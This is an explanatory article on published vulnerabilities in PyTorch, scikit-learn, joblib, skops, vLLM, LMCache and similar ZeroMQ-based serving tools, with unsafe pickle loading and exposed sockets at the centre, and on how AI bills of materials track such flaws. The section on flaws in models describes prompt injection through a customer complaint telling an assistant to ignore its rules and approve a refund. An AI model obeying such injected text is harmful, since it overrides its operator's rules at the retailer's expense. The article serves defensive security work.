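# Known vulnerabilities in machine-learning frameworks and agent SDKs, and how an AI bill of materials tracks them

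## Software dependencies, known vulnerabilities and bills of materials

Machine-learning systems run largely on open-source software. A company that trains a model with PyTorch, answers requests with vLLM and connects the model to its customer records through LangChain has written only a small part of the code it runs. The rest, like any code, has security flaws. When somebody finds one, the maintainers usually publish a notice listing the affected versions, and attackers can read it too. An AI bill of materials is an inventory of what an AI system contains, and one of its main uses is to let a company check its software against those notices.

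### Packages and what they bring with them

A package is a bundle of code, with a name and version number, that programmers install instead of writing it themselves. Python is the main language of machine learning, and its packages mostly come from one public repository, the Python Package Index (PyPI). An installer such as pip downloads them, usually as wheels, which are prebuilt archives that need no compiling on the user's machine. Almost anyone can open an account and upload packages. vLLM's page on PyPI includes the repository's warning that it is "a repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them".

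A dependency is a package that other code needs to run. A project's direct dependencies are the ones its developers asked for by name. The packages that those dependencies need, at any depth, are transitive dependencies. A developer who installs vllm also gets torch (PyPI's name for PyTorch), even if "torch" appears nowhere in the project's own files.

The developer may have little control over which version of torch is installed. In *Phase2 Pip Requirements Fails*, a thread on the forum of the competition site AIcrowd, a participant wanted to install vllm with a version of torch newer than 2.6. The vllm releases from 0.6.4 to 0.7.3 required exactly torch 2.5.1, so pip reported a conflict and stopped. The error at least alerted the user to the problem. One engineer, writing on the PyTorch blog in 2026, found that on Linux machines with ARM processors, a single package in vLLM's dependency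 tree could make pip silently replace the installed torch with a build that could not use the GPU.

Security also depends on the versions of a package's dependencies. vLLM's maintainers fixed a model-loading flaw in their own code but later learned that the fix had no effect on PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, according to the advisory reproduced in Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw*. A company running the patched vLLM with an older PyTorch was therefore still vulnerable, even if another company running the same vLLM version was not.

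Python programs run inside environments, which are separate sets of installed packages. An environment normally holds one version of each package, so a team whose tools need different versions keeps several environments. The vLLM documentation has also recommended a fresh environment for vLLM, because its wheels contain compiled code that works only with particular builds of PyTorch.

### Frameworks, serving engines and agent SDKs

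An ML framework is a library for building, training or running models. PyTorch does arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, calculates how each weight in a neural network should change, and moves this work onto GPUs. scikit-learn covers older and smaller methods, such as classifiers that sort text into categories. Ray, often used alongside them, spreads Python work over many machines, and ML teams use it for training jobs too big for one computer.

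A serving engine keeps a model in memory and answers requests over a network. vLLM is among the most popular, and much of its code deals with packing many users' requests onto the same GPU efficiently. PyTorch's developers describe vLLM as deeply integrated into PyTorch, which it uses as a common interface to hardware from different makers. vLLM also changes fast. According to its release notes, version 0.20.0 alone included 752 commits from 320 contributors, 123 of them new to the project. Few of the companies running vLLM have probably read much of what changed.

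A language model only produces text, so developers use a library called an agent SDK to connect it to other software. The SDK assembles the prompt, sends it to the model and reads the reply. If the reply requests a tool, such as a search of an order database, the SDK runs the tool and returns the result to the model for the next step. LangChain is a well-known example. Many projects include its base package, langchain-core, as a transitive dependency because their developers installed langchain, which depends on it.

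Attackers can reach these kinds of software in different ways. A framework opens files, including model files that somebody else made. A serving engine listens on a network port. An agent SDK passes text from customers and web pages to a model, then acts on the model's output.

### A customer-support assistant

The example is a fictional online retailer that has built an assistant to answer customers' questions. The software is installed in three environments.

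| Environment | What happens there | Packages |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Engineers adapt a language model to past support conversations and train a small classifier that sorts incoming tickets | torch 2.5.1, scikit-learn 1.4.1.post1, ray 2.51.0 |
| Serving | The adapted model answers requests over the company network | vllm 0.24.0, with its own newer torch |
| Agent | Code receives customers' messages, calls the model and looks up orders | langchain-core 0.3.80 |

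The retailer is fictional, but the versions are real releases, and each of the five numbered ones has at least one published vulnerability. (The suffix in 1.4.1.post1 marks a small corrective re-release.) A working system would contain many more packages, quite possibly hundreds.

The retailer has two copies of torch. vLLM had already moved to torch 2.11 by version 0.20.0, so the copy in the serving environment is far ahead of the 2.5.1 used for training. Teams tend to leave a training environment alone once it has produced a good model, but they upgrade the serving environment for speed and to support new models. Someone at the retailer who asks which version of torch they use will get different but correct answers from different people.

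### From discovery to advisory

A vulnerability usually first becomes known through a private report. A researcher, user or maintainer notices that some input makes the software do something it should not, and tells the people who can fix it. vLLM's maintainers, for instance, ask for such reports through the Security Advisories feature of GitHub, which hosts their code.

The maintainers then have to decide whether the report describes a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that somebody can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. This excludes bugs with no security impact but generally includes insecure default settings. The Program acknowledges that cases involving default settings need judgment and can lead to disputes. If they confirm the vulnerability,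 everyone involved often keeps it secret under an embargo while the maintainers write a fix. The Program does not prescribe how long an embargo should last.

The flaw eventually gets a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier, such as CVE-2025-32434, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The CVE Program lets many organizations assign these identifiers, including software makers, open-source projects and vulnerability researchers. The organization most closely tied to the product, often its maker, gets to decide first whether to assign one. If the flaw is already public and that organization does not respond within 72 hours, others can decide.

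Maintainers typically release the fixed version on the day of disclosure, together with an advisory that lists the affected versions and the version that repairs them. The CVE Program requires the organization that assigned the CVE number to publish a record within 72 hours of disclosing the number, and prefers that it do so within 24. The record must name at least one product that the flaw affects or may affect, but naming a fixed version is only recommended. Record owners may later correct, merge, split or reject their records.

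A "known" vulnerability is one that somebody has made public, normally with an identifying number. It may not have a fix, since the CVE Program wants numbers for unfixed flaws too, and for flaws in products that their makers no longer repair. It may also never have been used to attack a real system. Many real flaws are not known in this sense, because nobody has found them yet, they are under embargo, or a maintainer fixed them as ordinary bugs without telling anyone.

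A search for known vulnerabilities also finds only those published by the date of the search. OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026), an entry in an open database of flaws in open-source packages, covers vLLM from 0.20.2rc0 up to the fix in 0.26.0. That range includes the retailer's version, 0.24.0, which contained the flaw from the day it was released. The CVE record appeared on 13 August 2026, so an engineer who searched the CVE list on 12 August would not have found it. The flaw was left by an incomplete fix for an earlier vulnerability, so some people who upgraded to avoid the first vulnerability installed the second.

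If many products are vulnerable because they share the same vulnerable code, the CVE Program allows only one CVE for all of them. A product should get its own CVE if it used another product's feature insecurely when a secure way existed, because the mistake is then its own. Otherwise, a flaw in torch is listed once, under torch's name, even if thousands of systems contain torch. Nobody will publish a notice about the retailer's assistant, so the retailer has to know that the assistant contains torch.

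### Flaws in the software and flaws in the model

The vulnerabilities described so far are in code. A flaw in torch 2.5.1 is in particular lines, which every copy of that release contains and a later release can remove. Language models have weaknesses of a different kind. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines prompt injection as causing a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. For example, a customer of the retailer might write at the end of a complaint that the assistant should ignore its rules and approve a refund. In the survey, jailbreaking means getting a model to break its safety policies, which can be one of the aims of a prompt injection.

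No version of torch or vllm fixes this weakness, because it lies in how the model responds to text. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list defenses such as stricter prompts, output checks and rate limits, which make an attack less likely to succeed but don't remove the weakness. They place vulnerable dependencies in a separate stage, packaging and supply chain, where the remedies include dependency scanning and software bills of materials.

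An AI bill of materials can record which model a system uses, which helps if someone has published a warning about that model. But looking up a model's name and version will not settle whether it is vulnerable to evasion attacks, in which an attacker fools a model with manipulated input. That requires testing. SPDX, a project that maintains a standard format for bills of materials, seems too hopeful when it suggests that its AI inventory would quickly identify such problems.

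One attack can still use both kinds of flaw. An injected instruction may lead the model to produce a particular piece of text, and a bug in the agent SDK may then let that text do more harm than a bad answer would. Only the bug has a range of affected versions and a fixed version, so it alone will show up when the retailer compares its packages with advisories. The bug isn't disqualified from getting a CVE number because it involves AI. The CVE Program forbids its numbering organizations to decide on the type of technology alone, and names artificial intelligence and machine learning as examples.

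### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on one another. A component is one separately identifiable piece, such as torch 2.5.1. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from more than a dozen other countries set out the current baseline in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which compares an SBOM to a list of ingredients where each ingredient may have ingredients of its own. An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) covers a whole AI system, including its models, datasets and infrastructure as well as its software. Official documents usually call it an "SBOM for AI", and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) treats the two terms as equivalent. The G7 Cybersecurity Working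 Group's voluntary guidance (2026) says the AI part adds to the ordinary SBOM rather than replacing it, since AI systems are also software. The retailer's AI BOM would therefore list torch twice, along with the adapted model and the support conversations used to adapt it.

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says in its short notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that the inventory helps when an organization combines it with the right tools. For known vulnerabilities, that means checking the entries against advisories. CISA expects a company to be able to find the components that a new advisory covers, and also to conclude that it is safe if the component is not on its list. The second use requires a much more complete list, because a package that somebody forgot to record looks the same as one that is not there.

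For each new advisory, the retailer needs to check whether the system contains an affected version of the component and, if so, whether the flaw matters there. The model-loading flaw in PyTorch before 2.6.0 affects the version used for training, but serving has no affected version. Whether the flaw matters in training depends on where the jobs get their model files. If they load only files that the same team saved earlier, and nobody else can write to the storage, an attacker has no obvious way to exploit it. If an engineer starts from a pretrained model downloaded from a stranger's public page, that stranger may be able to exploit the flaw through the model file.

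## Unsafe model loading in PyTorch and scikit-learn

PyTorch has saved models as ZIP archives by default since version 1.6.0, according to its documentation page *Serialization semantics*. Most of the archive is data, in a folder that holds the weights as plain numbers. Beside that folder is a small file called data.pkl, which contains instructions for putting the numbers back together into Python objects. These instructions can also run other code, so opening a stranger's model can give an attacker control of the computer.

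### How a pickle runs code

The data.pkl file is in pickle format, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A program saves an object by turning it into bytes (serialization) and loads it by turning the bytes back into an object (deserialization). This is easy for numbers and text but harder for objects of programmer-defined classes, because Python may need to run a particular function to rebuild them. Pickle therefore stores a short program for rebuilding the object, and loading the file runs that program.

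The loader keeps a stack, a pile of values that it adds to and takes from at the top. For a dictionary of model weights, loading goes roughly like this:

1. The loader reads the name of a class or function, such as OrderedDict in Python's collections module. It imports the module if necessary and puts the class on the stack.
2. It reads plain values, such as numbers and strings, and puts them on the stack too.
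3. At a "call" instruction, it takes the class or function and its arguments off the stack, calls it, and puts the result back.
4. Further instructions fill the new object with its contents, here the names and weights of the model's layers.
5. At a "stop" instruction, it hands the finished object to the program that asked for it.

The danger is in steps 1 and 3. The file names the function to call, and ordinary pickle accepts any function that Python can import, including those that run operating-system commands. Pickle is designed to call functions named in the file, so an attacker doesn't need to exploit a bug. The call happens during loading, so checking the loaded object afterwards is too late. A malicious file can also return a working model, so the engineer who loaded it may notice nothing.

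The attacker's code runs with the permissions of whoever opened the file. On the retailer's training machine, those permissions probably give access to years of customer conversations, and perhaps to cloud passwords.

PyTorch's standard loading function, torch.load, inherits all this because it uses pickle. So does joblib, the library that many scikit-learn users save their models with. (Programs that exchange pickles over a network have the same problem, and LangChain has had trouble with a serialization format of its own.)

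Model files made inside a company can also be unsafe. *BC-Breaking Change*, a 2024 notice on PyTorch's developer forum, cites an incident at ByteDance in which an intern attacked large training jobs, partly by putting malicious code into model checkpoints. Checkpoints are saved copies of a model, often from partway through training, and colleagues routinely load each other's.

### The restricted loader

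PyTorch's code change *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* introduced a setting to address the arbitrary code execution that Python's ordinary unpickler allows. With `weights_only=True`, `torch.load` uses a different unpickler, which cannot import anything while it reads the file. It calls only functions and classes on an approved list, such as those for tensors (PyTorch's arrays of numbers), dictionaries and basic Python types. If the file names anything else, loading stops with an error. Programmers can add trusted classes to the list.

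The developers left the setting off by default, presumably because many existing files contained objects that the restricted loader would reject. Calling torch.load with only a file name therefore still used ordinary pickle. PyTorch began warning in version 2.4 that the default would change, and changed it in 2.6, describing the change as "an important security improvement measure".

Users can bypass the new default by setting weights_only=False. When the restricted loader rejects a file, its error message lists rerunning the command with this setting as the first of two options, with a warning to do so only if they trust the source. An engineer rushing to load an old checkpoint may not consider that warning carefully.

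### CVE-2025-32434

On 18 April 2025, PyTorch disclosed that a model file could run commands even when loaded with weights_only=True. The advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-53Q9-R3PM-6PQ6* (2025), contains the report by Ji'an Zhou, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, who had run commands this way. Zhou pointed out that PyTorch's official documentation described the setting as safe, so people who knew about the danger of pickle were using it for protection.

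The attack bypassed the restricted unpickler by using TorchScript archives, an older PyTorch format that stores a model's code along with its weights. Zhou and Song (2025), in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, explained that torch.load still supported these archives when weights_only was True. They found several vulnerabilities in the TorchScript engine and combined them to execute code.

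The flaw affects every PyTorch version before 2.6.0. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates it 9.3 out of 10 under version 4 of CVSS, the standard system for scoring severity. Tenable's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) also lists a score of 9.8 under version 3, and both scores count as critical.

The source code of PyTorch 2.6.0 blocks the second attack route by refusing to open TorchScript archives when weights_only is True. It also refuses another old format, based on .tar files, in that mode. PyTorch published 2.6.0 on 29 January 2025, according to *Weekly Project News*, a newsletter that follows the project. The fix was therefore available eleven weeks before the flaw was disclosed, and anyone who upgraded promptly was already protected from it.

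People who cannot upgrade may get a patched older version from their Linux distribution. Fedora's patch for PyTorch 2.5.1 has the CVE number in its file name, but it only makes PyTorch refuse .tar files. By Zhou and Song's account, that change alone would leave the TorchScript route open, so a team using such a build should check that it refuses both formats. Debian's security tracker entry, *CVE-2025-32434*, lists a patched 1.7.1 for one Debian release but lists 1.13.1 as vulnerable in a later one, with the remark "Minor issue".

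The retailer's training environment has torch 2.5.1, so a search for known vulnerabilities will find CVE-2025-32434. The flaw adds danger only if the training scripts call torch.load with weights_only=True, the protection it bypasses. If the scripts don't set weights_only, torch 2.5.1 uses ordinary pickle, and a malicious file can already run code. Upgrading to 2.6.0 or later helps in both cases because it repairs the protection and turns it on by default.

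### Later flaws in the same loader

Zhou found another flaw the following year, in the restricted unpickler itself. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (published 27 January 2026) describes two missing checks behind CVE-2026-24747. Pickle has instructions for putting an entry into a dictionary, and the unpickler let a file apply them to objects that were not dictionaries. It also did not check that the number of elements a file declared for an array matched the data in the archive.

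Either mistake can corrupt the program's memory. An attacker who controls the corruption well enough may be able to run code, though this takes more work than naming a function in a pickle. The flaw affects versions before 2.10.0. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), the official record, includes an assessment by CISA, which had found no exploitation as of 30 January 2026. (The advisory lists the package as "pytorch" although its name on PyPI is "torch"; a second entry, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), uses the right name.)

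This flaw scored 8.8, one point below the 9.8 that CVE-2025-32434 received under version 3 of CVSS. The difference comes entirely from the user interaction metric. The scorers decided that an attack using the newer flaw requires a user to load the file, but that an attack using the older one requires no user action, even though somebody has to load a file there too. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the newer flaw is less severe.

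The effect of a call to torch.load therefore depends on both the version and the setting:

| torch version | weights_only=False | weights_only=True | Setting not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2.6.0 | Ordinary pickle: the file can run code | Open to CVE-2025-32434 and CVE-2026-24747 | Same as False |
| 2.6.0 up to, but not including, 2.10.0 | Ordinary pickle | Open to CVE-2026-24747 | Same as True |
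| 2.10.0 and later | Ordinary pickle | Both flaws fixed | Same as True |

No version of PyTorch makes weights_only=False safe. An administrator can also restore the old default for a whole program by setting an environment variable, without changing the program's code. A bill of materials that lists torch 2.11 therefore doesn't show which column of the table applies.

PyTorch deprecated TorchScript in version 2.10 and directs users to the newer torch.export. In March 2026, a user reported in *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize* (ez-lbz, 2026) that torch.export.load had no setting to enforce safe loading. According to the report, a file could mark its own weights as needing pickle, and the function would then fall back to the unrestricted loader. This is a user's submission to a vulnerability database, so it deserves less weight than PyTorch's own advisories. It describes the same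 sort of mistake as in 2025, in which a safe loading path existed but a file could bypass it.

### How vLLM's fix came undone

Applications that call torch.load can have vulnerabilities of their own. vLLM downloads models from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can share them, and its loading code called torch.load with weights_only left off. MITRE's *CVE-2025-24357* (2025) records this as a flaw in vLLM. The maintainers fixed it in version 0.7.0 in January 2025 by turning the setting on.

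PyTorch's disclosure in April showed that that fix did not protect anyone running a PyTorch version before 2.6.0. vLLM's maintainers published a second advisory, which OSV reproduces. Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw vllm* lists every vLLM release before 0.8.0 as affected.

vLLM's users could not easily have avoided this by upgrading PyTorch on their own, because the first releases with the fix were among those that insisted on torch 2.5.1, where the fix failed. Somebody who read the January advisory, installed 0.7.0 and closed the ticket had done everything the advisory asked and was still vulnerable.

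vLLM's original advisory, copied in Corgea's *vllm*, notes that most models now use safetensors, a file format the flaw does not affect. The retailer's version, vllm 0.24.0, came well after both fixes.

Source-code checkers can give outdated reassurance in the same way. *B614*, a rule in the popular Python checker Bandit, flags risky calls to torch.load and recommends weights_only=True as a safe alternative. If the retailer's engineers follow that advice on torch 2.5.1, the warning disappears but the code remains vulnerable to CVE-2025-32434. Other projects were slow to adopt the setting. ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's library for running models, added it to two of its scripts in April 2026 (*Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints*).

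### scikit-learn and joblib

A scikit-learn model often consists of several Python objects rather than a set of weights. The retailer's ticket classifier, for instance, has a vocabulary, some settings and a chain of processing steps. People usually save such models with pickle or joblib, which builds on pickle and handles large arrays more efficiently. joblib's documentation warns users never to load files from untrusted sources, because joblib.load can run arbitrary Python code. scikit-learn's guide to saving models has a similar warning.

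CVE-2020-13092 covers scikit-learn up to 0.23.0 and describes how joblib.load will run commands from an untrusted file. The record includes a note that third parties dispute it, arguing that the documentation calls the function unsafe and that users are responsible for using it securely.

The version limit in this record is misleading. Release 0.23.0 was the newest at the time, and no later release has stopped joblib.load from running code. The retailer's scikit-learn, 1.4.1.post1, falls outside the range, so a scanner that relies on the range will not flag it, even though a malicious joblib file would still work against it.

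joblib has records of its own. CVE-2024-34997 concerns a function in joblib 1.4.2 that reads stored arrays, and the maintainers dispute it because they use that function only for cached files that the user already trusts. CVE-2022-21797 is a more ordinary bug. One option of joblib's tool for running tasks in parallel accepted a piece of text and executed it as Python code, and joblib changed this in 1.2.0.

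CVE-2024-5206 is a different kind of scikit-learn flaw, and the retailer does have an affected version. It involves TfidfVectorizer, a class that turns text into numbers by counting the words in each document and giving more weight to words that few documents contain. Developers can set it to discard certain words, such as those that appear in only one document. Up to version 1.4.1.post1, the class left the discarded words out of its calculations but kept them in an attribute called stop_words_, and saving the model saved them too.

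Suppose a customer once typed a password into a support ticket. Because the password appears in only one ticket out of thousands, the vectorizer moves it to its list of discarded words. Anyone who receives the model file can read it there, though the engineers reasonably assume it is gone. The victim is the customer, rather than the person who opens the file, as with a malicious pickle.

scikit-learn removed the attribute's contents in 1.5.0. Its release notes also advise users to retrain old models or clear the attribute by hand, because upgrading the library does not change files that already exist. The retailer could install a fixed scikit-learn tomorrow and still send a partner a classifier with the password in it. To find such files, the company needs to know which version trained each model, as well as which version is installed now.

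The fix covers only words the developer asked to discard. By default, the vectorizer discards nothing, so a password in a ticket becomes part of the vocabulary, which the model needs to work. No advisory will list that as a flaw, and the engineers would have to remove the password from the training data themselves.

### Is a documented danger a vulnerability?

The dispute over joblib.load raises the question of whether a function's ability to run an attacker's code counts as a vulnerability when the documentation clearly describes it.

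PyTorch's *Security Policy*, in the version included with 2.6.0, lists untrusted models among several dangers that it does not count as vulnerabilities in PyTorch. It says in bold that "Pytorch models are programs". On this view, running an untrusted model is like running an untrusted Python script, and the harm such a script does is not a vulnerability in Python. The policy tells users never to load an untrusted checkpoint with `weights_only=False`, and to run untrusted models in an isolated environment such as a container.

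There is also a practical argument for this position. An advisory is useful mainly because it identifies a safe version, and joblib.load will never have one unless it is redesigned in a way that breaks everybody's old files. A record that covered every version would trigger alerts for every scikit-learn user indefinitely, including the large majority who load only their own models. The actual record stops at 0.23.0, which avoids those alerts but wrongly suggests that later versions are different.

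The researchers reply that people do not treat models as programs. They download models by the thousand, and many who would hesitate to run a stranger's script would still load a stranger's weights. A warning in the documentation protects only those who read it. The CVE Program's rules partly support this view, since they generally count insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. PyTorch's maintainers evidently decided in the end that the warning was not enough, since they changed the default even though this broke compatibility with old files.

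Zhou accepted that `weights_only=False` is well known to be unsafe, but reported that the documentation had wrongly described `weights_only=True` as safe. PyTorch acknowledged the flaw, and its policy on documented dangers gave it no reason to reject the report.

The most workable test seems to be whether the software fails to do what its makers said it would. joblib.load has no vulnerability by this test, because it does what the warning describes. torch.load with weights_only=True had one, and so did vLLM, whose users asked it to download and serve a model and had no reason to expect that the model could run commands on their server.

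CVE-2026-24747 is a harder case for this test because PyTorch had already weakened its security claim by then. The policy shipped with 2.6.0 called the restricted mode "secure to our knowledge", while acknowledging that it had a much larger attack surface than safetensors. The change history of PyTorch's documentation shows that on 27 October 2025 the developers added that the mode does not prevent denial of service and that memory corruption "might still be possible". Three months later they published an advisory for memory corruption in that mode.

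An engineer who reads that joblib.load runs code by design can decide not to use it on untrusted files. A general warning that memory corruption might be possible doesn't identify which files to avoid, so engineers still need to be told when someone finds a specific vulnerability and which version fixes it.

This division of responsibility means an inventory can't find every case of unsafe loading. When vLLM called torch.load carelessly, the mistake got a CVE because vLLM is a public product with many users. If one of the retailer's engineers makes the same mistake in a private training script, it will never appear in any database. The bill of materials can show that torch and joblib are installed, but somebody has to search the retailer's own code for calls that load files.

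### Safetensors

Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to avoid the problem. A safetensors file begins with a header listing each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file, followed by the numbers themselves. The format has no instruction for importing a module or calling a function, so the loader has nothing to run and does not need to recognize every dangerous request, as a pickle loader with an approved list must.

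A loader can still have ordinary bugs, for example in how it handles a header with false sizes. Hugging Face and its partners commissioned a review from the security firm Trail of Bits (2023), and Hugging Face reported that the review found no critical flaw leading to code execution. Trail of Bits cautions that such reviews are time-limited and that readers should not treat the findings as a complete list of defects.

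PyTorch's security policy calls safetensors the safest option and also the most restricted. A safetensors file contains only tensors, so the code needed to run the model must come from elsewhere. It may come from a well-known library or from Python files that the model's author uploaded with the weights. A malicious author can put an attack in those Python files, and safetensors doesn't prevent it. The format also doesn't show who made the weights or whether they were trained to misbehave. The retailer's assistant could load a safetensors model without incident and still give customers answers that an attacker chose.

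Converting an older model from pickle to the safe format still requires loading the pickle. Hugging Face offered an online service for this. In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could take over the service by submitting a malicious model for conversion, The Hacker News reported. The attacker could then hijack other models that people sent for conversion, so someone could download a file in the safe format whose contents the attacker had altered. The attacker could also propose changes to any repository on the site while posing as Hugging Face's conversion bot.

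### skops

Safetensors stores only tensors, so it is of little use for the retailer's ticket classifier, which includes a vocabulary and a chain of processing steps. The skops library is meant for sharing scikit-learn models like this one. It saves a model as an archive that describes the objects without using pickle, and it loads only types that it trusts by default or that the user has approved. Before loading a file, the user can list the types in it that skops does not trust by default.

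This is the same strategy as PyTorch's restricted loader, and it has had similar problems. According to the records for CVE-2025-54412 and CVE-2025-54413, versions up to 0.11.0 contained inconsistencies that let an attacker hide what a file would do. A user could see harmless names in the list of types, approve them and still run the attacker's code. The maintainers fixed both flaws in 0.12.0.

A third record, CVE-2025-54886, concerns a skops function that loads a model through its model card, the document that describes the model. The function applied the usual checks to files in skops format but silently loaded most other files with joblib, which has no such checks. An attacker could therefore bypass the checks by supplying a different kind of file. skops 0.13.0 fixed this.

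Even a version of skops with no known flaws depends on the user's judgment. The list of unfamiliar types may contain a dozen names from packages the engineer has never heard of, and the easiest response is to approve them all. The retailer would still be better off with skops than with joblib for models from outside the company, but it would have to follow advisories for one more package in its training environment.

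## Exposed network services in serving and training software

Serving engines and distributed training tools take in data over the network, mostly from other parts of the same system, and many accept it from anyone who can connect. An attacker who reaches one of these internal connections may be able to run commands without waiting for a user to load a malicious model file.

### Why the software opens ports

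Large models often don't fit on a single GPU, and training one can take hundreds of GPUs. Engineers therefore split the work among several processes, often on several machines, and the processes must constantly exchange messages. In a Ray cluster, one machine assigns tasks and the others return results. vLLM can split a model across machines, or read the prompt on one machine and generate the reply on another.

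A program receives messages through a socket, which it attaches to a numbered port and one or more of the computer's network addresses. The address largely determines who can connect. Only programs on the same computer can connect to localhost, the address a computer uses for itself, while other machines can also connect to a routable address unless a firewall blocks them. A socket can also listen on all of the computer's addresses, which is convenient because the same configuration then works on any machine.

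The API that receives customers' questions usually requires a login, but internal sockets often don't, because their developers assume that only the operator's own machines can reach them. Authenticating each message would also take time and require distributing keys to all the machines. Pickle is convenient here too, because it lets Python processes send each other whole objects. vLLM's documentation makes the assumption explicit by requiring operators to keep such connections on a secured network, according to the advisory in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*.

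This is a reasonable design for a closed group of machines under one team's control. It fails if someone rents cloud machines with public addresses and forgets the firewall, or if an attacker has already broken into a less important machine on the same network.

### LMCache

A language model computes intermediate results, called the KV cache, while reading a prompt and uses them to generate every word of the reply. LMCache is an open-source add-on that stores these results so a serving engine can reuse them. If the retailer's assistant starts every conversation with the same long instructions, LMCache could save it a lot of computation.

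A cache inside the serving engine's process may disappear when the engine crashes. LMCache therefore has a multiprocess mode that runs the cache as a separate server (Chen and Lin, 2026, *Understanding LMCache MP Mode Transfer Paths*). Separate processes don't share memory, so the engine has to send the server either the data or a small handle for reading it from the GPU. These messages travel over ZeroMQ, a messaging library.

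On 7 October 2026 the security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192, a flaw in this connection. The server's socket has no authentication, and one type of message contains a pickled object. The server unpickles the object while it is still reading the message, before it checks the message's type, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026). Because a pickle can run code as it loads, an attacker can run code on the server by sending a single message.

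The flaw dates from version 0.3.9, released in October 2025. No fixed version existed on the day of disclosure, but the maintainers have since repaired the flaw in 0.5.6. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a partly machine-written summary of the maintainers' advisory from 16 October, the new version replaces pickle with MessagePack, a plain data format, and accepts only listed types. The message format also changed, so operators will presumably have to upgrade the cache server and the serving engines' copies of LMCache together.

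Before that upgrade, the danger depends on how the operator runs LMCache:

| How LMCache runs | Who can reach the vulnerable socket |
|---|---|
| Inside a single vLLM process | Nobody, because it doesn't open the port |
| As a separate server, at the default address | Programs on the same machine |
| As a separate server, at a routable address | Any machine that can open a connection to it |

JFrog's severity score of 9.8 out of 10 applies to the last row. The default is much safer, but LMCache's own example for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, made the server listen on every address. A team that copied the example would have had the setup in the last row, perhaps without noticing. Version 0.5.6 changes the examples to use localhost.

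A firewall reduces the number of machines that can attack, but each machine it lets through can still run code on the server. That code has the permissions of the LMCache process, which ran as root, the administrator account, in the project's official container images. Code running as root controls everything in the container and can break out more easily, though it does not automatically control the whole machine. The 0.5.6 images use an ordinary account.

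LMCache may have further problems of this kind. The day before JFrog's disclosure, one GitHub user opened six reports alleging, among other things, that several other network services run commands without requiring a login. The Hacker News found no confirmation from the maintainers, so these reports are weak evidence so far. But one concerns an administration server that listened on every address in version 0.5.5, and the maintainers had already restricted it to localhost in test versions of 0.5.6.

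Some vLLM vulnerabilities also depend on LMCache. In vLLM releases before 0.30.0, a request with a malformed value could crash the engine if the deployment used LMCache's multiprocess connector (CVE-2026-105756). The retailer's vllm 0.24.0 predates the fix, but this flaw can't affect it without LMCache.

### ShadowMQ

LMCache was a late example of a mistake that researchers had been finding in AI software for two years. In 2024 the security company Oligo found that Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models, used ZeroMQ's recv_pyobj function on a socket that anyone could connect to. The function receives a message and unpickles it in one step. Oligo then found nearly the same code in other projects, and Lumelsky (2025) named the pattern in *ShadowMQ*.

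| Project | CVE | Date | What the maintainers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | Moved users to a newer engine |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | Added a check that the sender has a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with MessagePack |

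Some projects copied the vulnerable code. The vulnerable file in SGLang, another popular serving engine, begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers borrowed from both for their server. Lumelsky does not show direct copying for every project. Some developers may have made the mistake independently, because `recv_pyobj` is convenient and its documentation hardly mentions the risk.

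Some of these fixes are stronger than others. Switching to JSON or MessagePack removes the problem because neither format can specify a function for the receiver to call. NVIDIA's fix still uses pickle but rejects messages from anyone without the key, so an attacker who takes over a machine with the key could probably still run code on the others. According to the CVE record, vLLM's maintainers decided not to fix the old engine because it was already off by default and the newer one did not have the flaw. Anyone who turned the old engine back on in an affected version was still vulnerable.

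Two projects in the 2025 report had no complete fix. Microsoft's research system Sarathi-Serve remained vulnerable, and SGLang's maintainers had made only partial repairs. In 2026, Orca Security reported three more unsafe uses of deserialization in SGLang. Two of them, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060, affect the features that generate images and other media and that split serving work between machines. They let an attacker run code without logging in if the operator exposes those features to the network. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) listed another unsafe use of deserialization, in SGLang's backup system for models made of many specialized sub-networks.

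The same combination of ZeroMQ and pickle turned up in other tools. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) covers KTransformers, a tool for running large models on modest hardware, where one mode opens the socket on all addresses. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-76850 Detail*, LMDeploy, another serving engine, checks that a message is of the right type only after unpickling it, much as LMCache does. These records don't establish whether anybody copied code, but they show that the pattern persisted after a year of publicity.

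It is hard to tell how many systems attackers could reach this way. Oligo searched the public internet for ZeroMQ's distinctive greeting and found thousands of sockets, some of which clearly belonged to production AI servers. But the greeting doesn't show whether the program behind it uses pickle, and many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ.

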